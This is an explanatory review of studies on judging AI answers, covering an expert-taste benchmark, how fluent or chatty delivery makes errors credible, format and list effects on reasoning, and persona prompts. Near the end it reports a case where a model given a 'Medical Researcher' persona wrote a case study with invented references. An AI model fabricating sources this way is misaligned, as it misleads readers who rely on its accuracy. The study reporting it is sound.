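Experts make a useful standard only if they agree with one another to some extent. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test of judgement in AI safety research with this problem in mind. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four reading each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

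Before these discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, the figure was 68% for preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues found from the transcripts that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations.

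The final test contains 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the first researcher in 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

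The 77% agreement figure is a rough estimate. For many pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for the first with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement rose to 83%. When they removed four proposals that each appear in ten of the 92 pairs, human agreement was about 70% and Fable 5's accuracy was 62%. One researcher supplied the labels for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the test partly measures how well a model matches that person's taste.

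*TASTE* does not test the effect of style. The same model wrote every proposal and polished it into a similar format of 200 to 250 words, which left little room for differences in length or layout. The researchers were also instructed to focus on the concepts and not just look for text that sounded like a language model. Small differences in wording may still have influenced the models, but style is unlikely to explain most of their disagreement with the researchers.

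Reversing the order of two proposals also changed a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed to focus on the idea itself. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations seemed to be based on this directness. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 of them, so the gain amounts to about three pairs.

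As these results show, model judges and experts can disagree even when answers have almost the same style. Their disagreement about explicit assumptions in the structured analyses therefore need not come from the judges liking how those analyses looked. The model judges may have had a different idea of what makes an analysis good.

Both the researchers and the models might have agreed more if they had put more work into the proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and apparently could not search the web. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, but most other models did not clearly improve with more effort.

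## Fluent and conversational answers that contain errors

The safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* could draw on their own expertise, but people who ask a chatbot a question often know too little about the subject to check the answer. If the answer is wrong but well written, they may have little besides the writing to judge it by.

Users rate an eloquent AI system that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers, according to research described in Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The university says fluent language makes the faulty chatbot just as credible.

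The two chatbots differ in both delivery and accuracy, so equal ratings have more than one explanation. Suppose eloquence adds *f* points to a rating and errors subtract *e* points. Then

rating of eloquent and wrong − rating of curt and correct = *f* − *e*,

which is zero whenever *f* and *e* are equal. If both are large, readers noticed the errors and penalised them, but good delivery made up the loss. If both are zero, readers missed the errors and didn't mind the curtness. Ratings for an eloquent, correct chatbot and a curt, incorrect one would distinguish these cases.

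Experiments in this area mostly measure credibility (how believable readers find the information or its source) or liking (how much they enjoy or prefer an answer). Neither is the same as judging the reasoning. A reader of the speed-limit answer might enjoy its tone and believe its figure for the neighbouring roads without considering whether the comparison supports the conclusion. Another might doubt the figure but agree that the argument would be good if the figure were right.

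### Wrong answers against short or clumsy ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), an early experiment, measured how heavily readers penalise errors compared with flaws in presentation. The researchers had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited them. Full-length answers had about 100 words and short ones about 50. Some versions contained factual errors, and others contained the spelling or grammatical mistakes of someone learning English. When the question was how to deal with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

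In the United States, 377 crowd workers compared the versions in pairs and chose the better one or called a tie. GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged the same pairs, and 20 people whom the paper calls experts judged a sample of 200. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the questions' subjects. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, the chess scale that arenas use. The table shows how many points each flaw took off the rating of a correct, full-length answer.

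| Judges | Half the length | Several major factual errors | Grammatical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 121 | 66 | 76 |
| Experts | 133 | 270 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 621 | 711 |
| Claude-1 | 268 | 341 | 416 |

Crowd workers penalised an answer almost twice as much for being short as for containing major errors. In their ratings, the correct answer led the one with major errors by 66 Elo points, which means it would win about 59% of comparisons between the two, counting a tie as half a win. In the experts' ratings it led by 270 points and would win about 83%.

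Wu and Aji's results only partly support their conclusion that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers that are short or ungrammatical. The crowd workers preferred full-length answers with major errors to short correct ones, but rated them only 10 points above answers with grammatical mistakes, which is hardly a preference. The experts rated answers with major errors far below both the short and the ungrammatical answers. They were more lenient with a single minor error, such as an invented name, and rated a full-length answer with one such error 108 points above a short correct answer. The experts' ratings are rough, though, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

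The crowd workers may have penalised errors only slightly because they were inattentive. Workers who choose at random push all the ratings closer together, and the crowd's verdicts agreed with the experts' barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even an inattentive worker can see that one answer is half as long as the other. The short answers also had room for less advice, so workers probably preferred the longer ones partly for their substance.

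Newer models have long since replaced both model judges, so the judges' heavy penalties for bad grammar are mainly of historical interest. The difference between the two groups of people still matters for arenas, whose voters may not read closely either.

### A chatty source of false health advice

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 participants, who believed they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information, either more or less conversationally. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who received the more conversational replies were more likely to find the information credible.

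Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines lack the human touch needed for intuition and subjective decisions. A conversational chatbot seems less mechanical, so users apply the shortcut less and trust the chatbot more. People also have a shortcut that favours machines. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) describes it as the assumption that computers are more objective than people and have no hidden intentions.

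A chatbot's human manner has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer, though it might be a sensible reason to trust the chatbot on questions of taste or tact. Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at detecting errors. It might raise their trust in true answers by the same amount.

The experiment also tested ways to encourage checking. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could click a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply, a third had to click it before continuing, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of the second group clicked the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked it, and the icon alone didn't reduce trust.

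People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, so the tool may not fully explain their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because trusting users had to click it too. Even so, learning that a claim lacks evidence gives people a new reason to reject it, but may not make them better at recognising the next false claim from its text.

A warm manner can also make errors more common. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained models to sound warmer and more empathetic, then compared them with the original versions on tasks that included medical advice. The warmer models were less accurate, and follow-up experiments traced the drop to warmth rather than to other effects of the training. If the same is true of commercial chatbots, the warmth that makes users trust them more may also make their answers less reliable.

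### The same text in different settings

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people. Each participant watched a video of ChatGPT typing short texts on general knowledge, watched a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking the same texts, or read them on what looked like a Wikipedia page. Half the texts were accurate and half contained errors, which made it possible to test whether a conversational setting hides errors or just raises trust in general.

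In both experiments, participants found information from the voice assistant more credible than information from the encyclopedia, and they were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones. They were also worse at this with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia in the second experiment, but the difference in the first was not statistically significant. Removing the brand names made no detectable difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on ChatGPT's reputation.

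Unlike a finished page, a video of a chatbot typing also controls how quickly the text appears, which might make it harder to compare sentences. Participants only watched someone else's conversation, so the experiments may have missed effects of taking part in one. Anderl and colleagues expect that these effects would make the conversational setting more persuasive.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used still images instead of videos. Their 405 participants, mostly women and many of them students, read two true and two false health texts in Polish. The same texts appeared as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or discussion forum posts. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

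| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible the true texts seemed. The false ones, which promoted urine therapy and denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication, seemed more credible as a ChatGPT conversation than as an article. In this experiment, the conversational format therefore made people worse at telling true from false, rather than just more trusting. Participants still rated the true texts higher in every format, and the false texts' average rating stayed below the neutral midpoint.

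The forum post raised the credibility of false texts even more than the chatbot did, so the effect isn't specific to AI. The formats also differed in other ways, as the article included a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum user's name suggested medical expertise. The study used only two false texts, so the results may also depend on those particular claims. People who used language models more often were no more or less likely to believe what they read in the ChatGPT format.

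### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

One common explanation for why well-delivered errors appeal to people is processing fluency, or how easily a person can take in a message. Simple words, large type and strong contrast between text and background all increase it. Anderl and colleagues explain that people tend to find a message more credible when it is easier to process. People may treat that ease as a sign that the message is true.

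Repetition can have the same effect. People who have met a claim before process it more easily and are more inclined to believe it, whether or not it is true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a weak relationship of this kind, with participants giving slightly lower credibility ratings when the information was newer to them. Familiarity was also a slightly useful guide to truth, since the false texts seemed newer than the true ones on average. Relying on familiarity is a mistake only when a claim is familiar for reasons unrelated to its truth.

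In psychology, fluency refers to how easy a text feels to read, whereas "fluent language" usually means that a text is well written. An eloquent paragraph full of unusual words may therefore be harder to read than a curt answer.

Anderl and colleagues measured processing fluency by asking participants how clear and easy to understand the information was. They also measured enjoyment and social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. Participants rated all three on a scale from 1 to 7.

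| Setting | Ease of processing | Social presence | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: voice assistant | 5.61 | 3.41 | 4.60 |
| Experiment 1: chatbot | 5.95 | 3.72 | 4.96 |
| Experiment 1: encyclopedia | 5.97 | 2.49 | 5.24 |
| Experiment 2: voice assistant | 5.45 | 3.26 | 4.32 |
| Experiment 2: chatbot | 5.77 | 3.53 | 4.99 |
| Experiment 2: encyclopedia | 5.90 | 2.56 | 4.53 |

Social presence is a better candidate than ease of processing for explaining why participants found the conversational settings more credible. Both conversational settings scored higher than the encyclopedia on social presence. But participants found the voice assistant harder to follow than the encyclopedia, and the chatbot and the encyclopedia didn't differ significantly in how easy they were to follow.

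In the experiments, people who found the information easier to process also found it more credible. That fits the theory, but Anderl and colleagues asked about ease only after participants had rated every text, so believing the information may have made it seem clearer in retrospect. They warn that they can't establish that any of these feelings caused the credibility ratings, because they didn't vary the feelings independently. They suggest testing fluency directly by giving some readers the same text in a harder-to-read font.

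The other experiments test the theory less directly. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that fluent language may mask errors, but they matched the texts in content, length and structure across formats, so the quality of the language can't easily explain why results differed between formats. The Radboud result fits the theory if the eloquent chatbot was easier to follow, but eloquence could also have made the chatbot seem more competent or polite. The grammatical mistakes in Wu and Aji's experiment made answers harder to read, but they could also suggest that the writer was careless and might have got facts wrong too.

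### Longer explanations and unwarranted confidence

Longer explanations usually take more effort to read, so ease of reading doesn't easily explain any effect of length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations make people more confident that an answer is correct. The 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions unaided, so they had to rely on the explanation.

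The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, which participants couldn't see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". In an illustrative example, the model's confidence in a wrong answer is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

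Steyvers and colleagues measure two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct, when the model is right 80% of the time, has the right level of confidence overall but can't pick out the mistakes.

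People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and the three models answered only 50%, 55% and 63% correctly. Participants who were used to more reliable answers couldn't have known that these would be worse.

That problem doesn't affect the comparison of lengths, which came from a second experiment with 179 of the participants. They read explanations of three lengths, with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Participants were estimating whether the answer was correct, so their extra confidence was unwarranted even if the longer explanation was a better argument for the same answer,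 with more steps to check.

Confident or doubtful wording also affected people's estimates. When the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed, so tone can help readers if it accurately reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

People can be overconfident whether they read a model's explanations or retrieved passages. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged claims using model explanations, retrieved passages or both. When their judgements were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw only explanations were less confident than those who saw retrieved passages.

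### Belief, enjoyment and judged reasoning

The source that people enjoy or trust most in general may not be the one whose information they find most credible. In both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, participants enjoyed the voice assistant least on average but found its information more credible than the encyclopedia's. They also said that online encyclopedias were the most trustworthy of the three sources, but rated the same information as less credible when it appeared in one.

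These experiments also come closest to testing how people judge reasoning, because some of the errors were contradictions that a reader could find without outside knowledge. One text advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them. The advice is correct, but the reason makes no sense. A reader who rated this text highly credible might have missed the bad reason, or noticed it and still believed the advice. Other errors were purely factual, and the published comparisons combine both kinds, so they don't show whether a conversational setting makes bad reasons harder to notice.

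Wu and Aji tried to solve this problem by having judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This improved GPT-4's verdicts, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' verdicts. A separate question about reasoning would therefore need readers who are willing and able to check the argument.

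## Whether asking for a format changes the reasoning

Most of the experiments so far changed how an existing answer was presented. Users usually ask for a format before the model has written anything, so the request may also make the reasoning itself worse.

Lee and colleagues call this loss the format tax:

format tax = score for free-form answers − score for formatted answers.

A negative tax means the format helped. The study tested six openly available models and four closed ones on 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing tasks. The formats were markdown, LaTeX, and two that programs can easily read, JSON and XML.

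The markdown template for mathematics had two headings, "Reasoning" and "Answer", with ordinary text under each. The markdown results therefore provide evidence about headings but little about bullet points. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when the instructions asked for markdown.

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (open) | −3.7 | −4.2 | −5.8 |
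| Qwen3 8B (open) | −4.0 | −4.3 | −7.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | −0.2 | −4.3 | +0.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B (open) | −0.3 | −2.0 | +1.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B (open) | +2.9 | −1.4 | −6.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | −5.9 | −1.7 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | −2.5 | +0.3 | −14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | −1.7 | −0.6 | +7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 0.0 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | −0.3 | +3.5 | +11.9 |

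All six open models lost accuracy in mathematics, by an average of 3 points. Qwen3 32B fell from 84.4% to about 80%, a loss of 21 problems out of 500. Claude Haiku 4.5's gain of 0.9 points is fewer than five problems and could easily be chance, so the format seems to have made no difference to it.

The marking method affected these figures. In mathematics, 10.5% of all markdown answers failed under Lee and colleagues' original marking program but passed under the model judge, compared with 3.3% of free-form answers. Switching to the model judge cut the average tax across all formats in mathematics from 10.1 points to 6.6.

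Some of the gains on logic puzzles look like better reasoning. Lee and colleagues read 100 cases each from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano in which only the formatted answer was right, and found that most of the free-form failures were real mistakes in deduction. The template may have kept the models working through the clues in order. The layout a model uses without a template can also do harm. Nemotron often began its free-form answers with a markdown table and filled it in before working through the clues. It did better with a JSON template that put a reasoning field first.

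### The instruction and the decoder

Developers who need a strict format often use constrained decoding, in which software stops the model from writing any token that would break the format. Many researchers blamed this for the lost accuracy, because it can keep a model from writing what it otherwise would have. Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding.

Asking for a format lowered scores more than enforcing it did. Of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it when the prompt asked for the format but nothing enforced it. On average, the instruction lowered scores by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6.

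In mathematics, enforcing markdown raised the open models' average loss from 3 points with the instruction alone to nearly 6, and Qwen3 32B's from 4.2 to 10.0. In the worst case, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics in enforced XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Asking a chatbot for headings doesn't normally trigger constrained decoding, so the loss from the instruction alone is the relevant one for ordinary chat.

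Asking for a format may cause errors by changing how much reasoning the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than their free-form versions. When the free-form answer was right, the formatted one was most likely to be wrong if it was much shorter or much longer. A short answer may have skipped a necessary step, but a model may also write less because it is already failing to solve the problem.

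### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If models lose accuracy because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely, then rewrite their answers in the required format. This two-step method was significantly more accurate than formatting immediately in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2. Letting a model write a reasoning trace before a formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11.

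Rewriting sometimes did more than remove the loss from asking for a format. In mathematics, Qwen3 32B's rewritten markdown answers scored about 2.5 points higher than its free-form answers. Removing the loss would only have restored the free-form score, so the second pass probably also gave the model a chance to correct or finish its work.

The writing tasks used only LaTeX, and a control removed the markup before judging. Qwen3 32B's score fell by 6.8 points with the markup and by 7.8 without it, so the judge's response to markup can't explain the drop. Qwen3 8B's score fell by 13.7 points with the markup and by 10.1 without it, which suggests that the judge's response caused about a quarter of that loss. Writing first and converting to LaTeX afterwards reduced Qwen3 32B's loss to 0.5 points. Essays in markdown might have given a different result, because many model judges give markdown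 higher scores, which could hide worse writing.

### How much the format asks for

Asking for a format usually makes the prompt longer and requests more content, and either change could affect the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated these effects by writing a prose version of a long JSON instruction. Both versions asked for an account of the problem, the known values, the approach and a step-by-step solution with checks. The table gives accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems.

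| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 89.3% | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Detailed analysis in prose | 89.0% | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| Detailed analysis in JSON | 88.7% | 52.5% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36 points in total, 8 from the request for more detail and 28 from JSON. Most of the loss occurred because Fan had limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers reached that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its ordinary score. GPT-4o mini never reached the original limit, and raising it barely helped.

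Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so formatting doesn't reduce the accuracy of a model with capacity to spare. Results with simpler formats fit this idea. When the JSON had a single field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its 86.0% without JSON in the same batch of tests. This probably explains why Haiku lost no accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used a two-field template and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

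The evidence that formatting doesn't affect Sonnet's scores is weaker than the table suggests. In later reruns with the long JSON format, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model. But it is odd that such a change would affect only the long format, and the results would look the same if the format itself lowered Sonnet's scores.

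Fan also found that having the models reason first and format later recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. But some of the recovery may have come from asking for a simpler format, since the instruction for this test had 522 characters and the long JSON instruction had 1,774.

Stronger models may be less accurate on harder problems when they have to answer in JSON. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from an American mathematics competition in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved 10 problems only in free form and 3 only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time, so the result is suggestive but could be due to chance.

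### The causal analysis of structured output

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, seem to contradict the idea of a format tax. They tested GPT-4o on eight sets of reasoning questions in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML (another format for programs), and found "no causal impact" in 43 of 48 scenarios.

In 2024, one team reported that format requirements damaged reasoning. A critic reran the tests with more closely matched prompts and found that the formats improved results. Because of this dispute, Yuan and colleagues built the plain and formatted prompts from one template and repeated each comparison under several versions of the instructions. They used the same kind of test as in the Opus example, counting the questions that a model answered correctly in only one of the two formats.

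The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of question set and format, each counted at two thresholds for statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, the format made a statistically significant difference in two combinations. JSON lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised its accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%. With 24 tests, chance alone would produce about one such result.

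"No causal impact" is too strong for the other combinations, because a test can miss a real effect. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two papers' results agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, simple formats with one place for reasoning and one for the answer had little effect on most of the stronger closed models, while smaller open models were more sensitive. Yuan and colleagues found a format effect in 7 of 24 results for these smaller models. The papers' results also agree that reasoning before answering helps, since OpenAI's o3, which does this by default, was the model least affected by format in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

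On reasoning questions, Lee, Fan and Yuan all scored the final answer, not the argument for it. If a format makes a model get more mathematics problems wrong, the model's reasoning has probably got worse. But a format could also make the model leave steps out of its written argument without making its answers less accurate, and a judge would be right to penalise those omissions.

### Whether lists leave out the inference

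Bullet points might harm reasoning. A writer can list several claims without writing "because" or "therefore", so nobody has to check whether one claim supports another. *Strategic Stories*, a 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article about planning at the manufacturer 3M, argued that "bullets leave critical relationships unspecified" because a list can express only three logical relationships, one of which is sequence.

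A bad answer to the speed-limit question shows the danger:

> - Accidents on the main road fell by a fifth.
> - Accidents on the neighbouring roads also fell by a fifth.
> - The new limit did not make the main road safer.

Each line reads like a finding. In prose, the writer would probably join the last two lines with "so", and the reader could then ask whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't, because roadworks might have kept traffic off the neighbouring roads while the new limit made the main road safer.

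A bullet point can contain "because", and a careless writer can put "therefore" between two unrelated claims. These words mark an inference, which makes it easier to challenge, but they don't show that anyone has checked it.

Connectives could matter more for a language model, since each word it writes influences the words that follow. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) treats phrases such as "as a result" and "in contrast" as pivotal points in a model's reasoning, and uses them to decide where to intervene. This is consistent with the idea that omitting them could change the reasoning, but the method does not compare lists with prose.

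There is no direct evidence on whether lists lead to worse inferences than prose. *Strategic Stories* bases its argument on business plans and reports no experiment. None of the studies of models had experts check the inferences in arguments written both as lists and as prose. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024) found that models performed worst with bullet points, but it compared bullet points only with other kinds of list, such as items on separate lines.

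In the closest test, *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 40 questions that called for explanations, advice or comparisons. One prompt banned lists and told the model to write "only in flowing prose paragraphs". Other prompts banned particular words. GPT-4o then compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The table shows the change in that rating.

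| Banned | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | −16.8% | −18.4% | −2.8% | −15.4% |
| "However", "therefore" and three similar words | −22.5% | −36.5% | −16.0% | −27.2% |
| "The" | −24.2% | −50.7% | −20.4% | −32.0% |

The results suggest that almost any unusual restriction makes these models write less complete answers. Banning connectives reduced coverage more than banning lists did, but banning "the", which doesn't link claims, reduced it even more. The ban on connectives also still allowed "because" and "so". Its effect is therefore weak evidence for the argument about missing inferences.

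The answers without lists contained fewer of the claims in the unrestricted answers, so the lower ratings don't just reflect a judge's preference for markdown. On eight of the questions, the three open models' prose answers were 89% as long as the unrestricted ones but included only 58% of their claims. That figure overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ, and the count ignores any new claims in the prose. The figure also measures only coverage, and an answer with fewer claims could connect them better.

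A judge who saw only the prose answer could easily miss the difference. When GPT-4o mini scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers one at a time, banning lists did not change its quality ratings. When it compared the two versions, it rated the prose 12.9% less comprehensive.

The loss seems to come from training chatbots to follow instructions. The same bans had small and inconsistent effects on versions of the three open models without that training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that the training ties a model's thoroughness to familiar templates, such as a numbered list with bold labels, so the model answers briefly when it can't use them. If so, asking for prose can weaken an answer, as asking for JSON can.

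Some developers tell their models to write prose by default. Anthropic at one time used its *system prompts*, the standing instructions it gives Claude, to tell the model to write reports and explanations without bullet points. The experiment did not test any Claude model's answers under such a ban, and a developer can train a model to write well in the style the developer asks for.

Writing first and restyling afterwards helped here too. Under the bans on commas and "the", Llama's answers were 49% of their usual length when it had to follow the ban from the start, and 96% when it answered freely and then rewrote them. Mistral's rose from 52% to 91%, and Qwen's from 13% to 59%. The researchers didn't try this with the ban on lists, and they measured the recovery only by length.

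## What persona prompts change in an answer

A persona prompt, such as "You are a careful philosopher", tells a model to answer as a given character or expert. It can change the vocabulary, tone and length of the answer, and may also change which considerations the model raises and whether it reaches the right conclusion.

Suppose someone asks whether a restaurant must be good because all 40 of its online reviews are positive. A model with no persona might answer:

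> Not necessarily. People who had a bad meal may not have bothered to write, and the owner may have deleted the complaints. I'd ask someone who has eaten there.

As a careful philosopher, it might answer:

> One should hesitate to infer quality from unanimity. The reviewers are a self-selected sample, since disappointed diners may have remained silent, and the proprietor may have removed dissenting voices. Independent testimony would carry greater evidential weight.

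The second answer sounds more expert, but it gives the same two reasons and the same advice. "Self-selected sample" is the technical name for a problem the plain answer had already described. The argument would have been better, and a judge could fairly have given it more credit, if the persona had led the model to add that other restaurants in town might also have only positive reviews, in which case the reviews can't show that this one is better.

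### Expert roles scored on six qualities

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested 38 expert roles, including cardiologist, economist and software architect. They assembled 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields, and GPT-4o mini answered each one with four kinds of prompt. The first gave no role, and the second gave a general instruction such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". For the third, software chose the role prompt closest in meaning to the question. For the fourth, Google's Gemini Flash picked the best role from a shortlist of close matches.

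Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Quality | No role | General expert | Closest role | Role picked from shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
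| Time-sensitive correctness | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |

Every kind of role prompt raised scores for depth and lowered scores for clarity. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall averages ranged from 4.35 to 4.39, with answers given no role scoring highest. Roles did slightly better on requests for advice, where the shortlist method averaged 4.40 and no role averaged 4.38. On requests for an explanation, answers with no role scored higher, 4.44 to 4.32.

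The gain in depth scores could easily reflect a bias in the judge. The researchers wrote the role prompts to encourage professional terminology, and the answers became longer, with more caveats and structured recommendations. A judge that treats terminology as depth would score the philosopher's answer about the restaurant above the plain one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour length, structure and jargon, and they had no human scores for comparison. But the judge marked the same answers down for clarity, so it didn't favour them on every measure.

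### Changing the judge and matching the length

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested both explanations. They took real requests in which a user had given a chatbot a role and made a second version of each without the role. Eight models responded to both versions. A simulated user then continued each conversation, with questions that could differ between versions. For each request, a language model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions based on the version without the role. Qwen3.5 397B, a large open model, used the checklist to score both sets of answers.

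Across four Qwen models, the persona raised expert depth by an average of 0.97 points on a five-point scale. Among pairs of answers that differed in length by no more than a fifth, the gain was 0.46 points. About half of the gain was therefore associated with extra length, though some of the added text may have been useful.

The researchers then had four judges score the same 200 pairs with the same checklists. The persona raised the depth score by 0.37 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, 0.35 with Qwen3.5 397B, 0.28 with GPT-5.4 and only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. The change in factual correctness ranged from +0.08 to −0.15, depending on the judge. All four judges scored plans, code and other documents as more complete with the persona, by 0.49 to 0.63 points.

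Three people also applied the checklists to 100 pairs without knowing which answers were written with a persona, and they agreed with Qwen about as often as they agreed with one another. This suggests that Qwen applied the checklists properly, but not that the checklists measured good reasoning. If a checklist item rewards specialist terms, both Qwen and people will reward those terms when they follow it.

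Some of the added depth was clearly substance. One request was for a way to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. When the request included "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can worsen a brain injury. The answer without the persona followed a generic method.

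In another case, a model with no persona refused to write a medical case study referring to nonexistent images. When given the persona "Medical Researcher", the same model wrote the study and invented references. Its depth score rose from 1 to 5, and its score for avoiding unsupported details fell from 5.0 to 2.6. A judge asked only about depth would have recorded a large improvement.

### Tests with answer keys

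If a persona helps a model reason, it should also help on questions with known answers. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects. The roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships such as "mother" and "friend". Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer").

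Across the open models tested, none of the roles assigned in prompts made answers significantly more accurate than a prompt without a role. Most roles made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject of the question led to slightly more accurate answers than other roles.

Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy considerably, but that automatic methods for choosing it in advance were often no better than picking at random. The gain in hindsight is weak evidence of hidden ability, because with 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one will often be right by luck.

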